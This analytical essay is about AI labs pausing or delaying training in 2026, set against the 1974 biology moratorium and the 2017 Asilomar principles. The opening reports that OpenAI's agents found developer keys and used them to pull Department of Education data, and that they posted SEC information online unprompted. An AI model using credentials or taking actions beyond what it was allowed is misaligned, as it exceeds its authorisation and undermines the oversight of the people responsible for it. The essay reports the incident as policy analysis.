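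On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Some had found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education. Others had taken freely available Securities and Exchange Commission information and, without being told to, posted it elsewhere online. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything secret. Within hours of the announcement, the company paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

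OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. This condition is about as loose as the one in the 1974 letter, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether the condition was met, while the biologists had to bring their case to a conference of their colleagues.

Anthropic postponed training its next model without first having an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he also announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the next generation of models needed better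 alignment, meaning behaviour in line with human intentions, and better protection against theft than the company could then provide.

Anthropic will delay training its latest AI model for at least six weeks, and longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In 2017, Nick Bostrom hoped that whoever was ahead would have a few months to spare, and by Amodei's account the leader now has about that much time or less.

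Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was not very impressed by the six-week delay. His forecasting group estimated that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that would have gone into the new model can still reach it in January. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI research works, but its reasoning is sound.

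One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the later stages as usual. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a public false claim. The new evaluators could in principle settle the question, which is a good argument for having them.

The 1974 moratorium was narrow, but it still mattered because it covered the experiments that the biologists feared most. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued using AI to speed up its research, the process that worried Amodei most.

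The delay does not seem to have hurt the company much with investors. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a public share sale on 19 November, and its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price can move for many reasons. AI stocks had fallen in September after the first calls for a slowdown, and Martin considered that fall a strong incentive against acting on the calls.

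### From "strict" measures to a waiting period

In 2017 the conference approved "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving AI without specifying any. The working group that Vincent Conitzer joined in October 2026 was effectively trying to specify them. Its leader wanted the conditions for going ahead to be specific and achievable, but everyone who stayed in the group had been sceptical from the start.

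Conitzer traced their disagreement to three pictures of what self-improvement might produce. The first was a much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems but mostly stays inside computers. Better cybersecurity would be a sensible precaution. In the second, AI would run factories and robots but still reason in terms people could follow. In the third, people would no longer understand what the AI was doing, and asking their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

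These pictures require different precautions, and there may be none that work against the third. Guests at Asilomar could have approved the 2017 principle with any of these pictures in mind, because its wording didn't specify one. The working group had to choose one and could not agree. Conitzer wanted clearer thinking about the possible outcomes before anyone went ahead. He didn't think that handing the safety research over to AI would solve the problem, since people would still have to build the last human-made system correctly.

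In his second essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period that avoids some of this difficulty. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei described self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that helps filter data to AI that builds its own successors without human involvement, and the rule would not require deciding where on that spectrum the danger begins.

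This is much closer to the containment rules of 1975 than to the 2017 principle. It specifies who must wait, what they must not do and for how long, and an evaluator inside the company could notice a breach. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is open to dispute, as were the biologists' categories of risk.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, a 14-day wait, which Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Lifland's group expected the full 60 to 90 days to delay the complete automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thought both waits were useful but too short, and wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it tried to negotiate a slowdown with China.

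The waiting period is a proposal, part of Amodei's "early outline" for American legislation. The outline also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That power resembles the trigger that the 2017 participants never agreed on. Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should stop states from passing stricter ones. Amodei thought it generally should not, and Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

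### How the two predictions fare

| Date | Event | Kind of restraint | Who had to do something |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | Call | Nobody |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Call | Nobody |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI halts some training | Deferral | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Call, with a commitment to outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
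| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Deferral | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Commitment without legal force | Six companies |
| November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Call for a law, commitment to a 14-day wait, deferral of pretraining | Anthropic |

Events have largely supported the first prediction. Some people called for a pause in the 2023 letter, before the hazards were very specific, but the heads of the leading companies joined them only after the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration of that summer. The deferrals are stronger evidence than the calls for a pause. OpenAI stopped training within hours of disclosing what its agents had done, which suggests that a concrete incident can make a company act when years of general warnings have not.

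The second prediction has also largely come true. No company persuaded its rivals to stop at the same time, and no one could penalise a company for ignoring a call to stop. The July signatories had expected this, writing that every company was under pressure not to slow down alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic each deferred some of their own work, so a strong version of the self-governance explanation, in which AI companies would never stop anything voluntarily, is wrong.

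Competition can prevent a joint pause even among people who care only about safety. Roger Dearnaley gave an example with rough numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if the company develops it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If the company stops alone, the chance falls to 60 per cent, so stopping looks more dangerous than continuing.

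But the rival can reason the same way about itself. Both companies then carry on, and at least one of them is wrong about which is safer. The biologists also tended to trust their own experiments more than other people's, but they stopped in 1974 when colleagues who were also stopping asked them to. Martin says the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down if it could be sure the other would not take advantage. Some people at Conitzer's event doubted that this was the right model.

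The lack of a pause in 2026 is better evidence about the industry the Asilomar participants went on to build than about what they could have agreed to in 2017. In January 2017 OpenAI was a year-old research laboratory and Anthropic did not exist. By late 2026 both were worth enormous sums, and the US government regarded their lead over China as a national asset. If agents had attacked a company in 2017, the participants might have found a short joint pause much easier to arrange.
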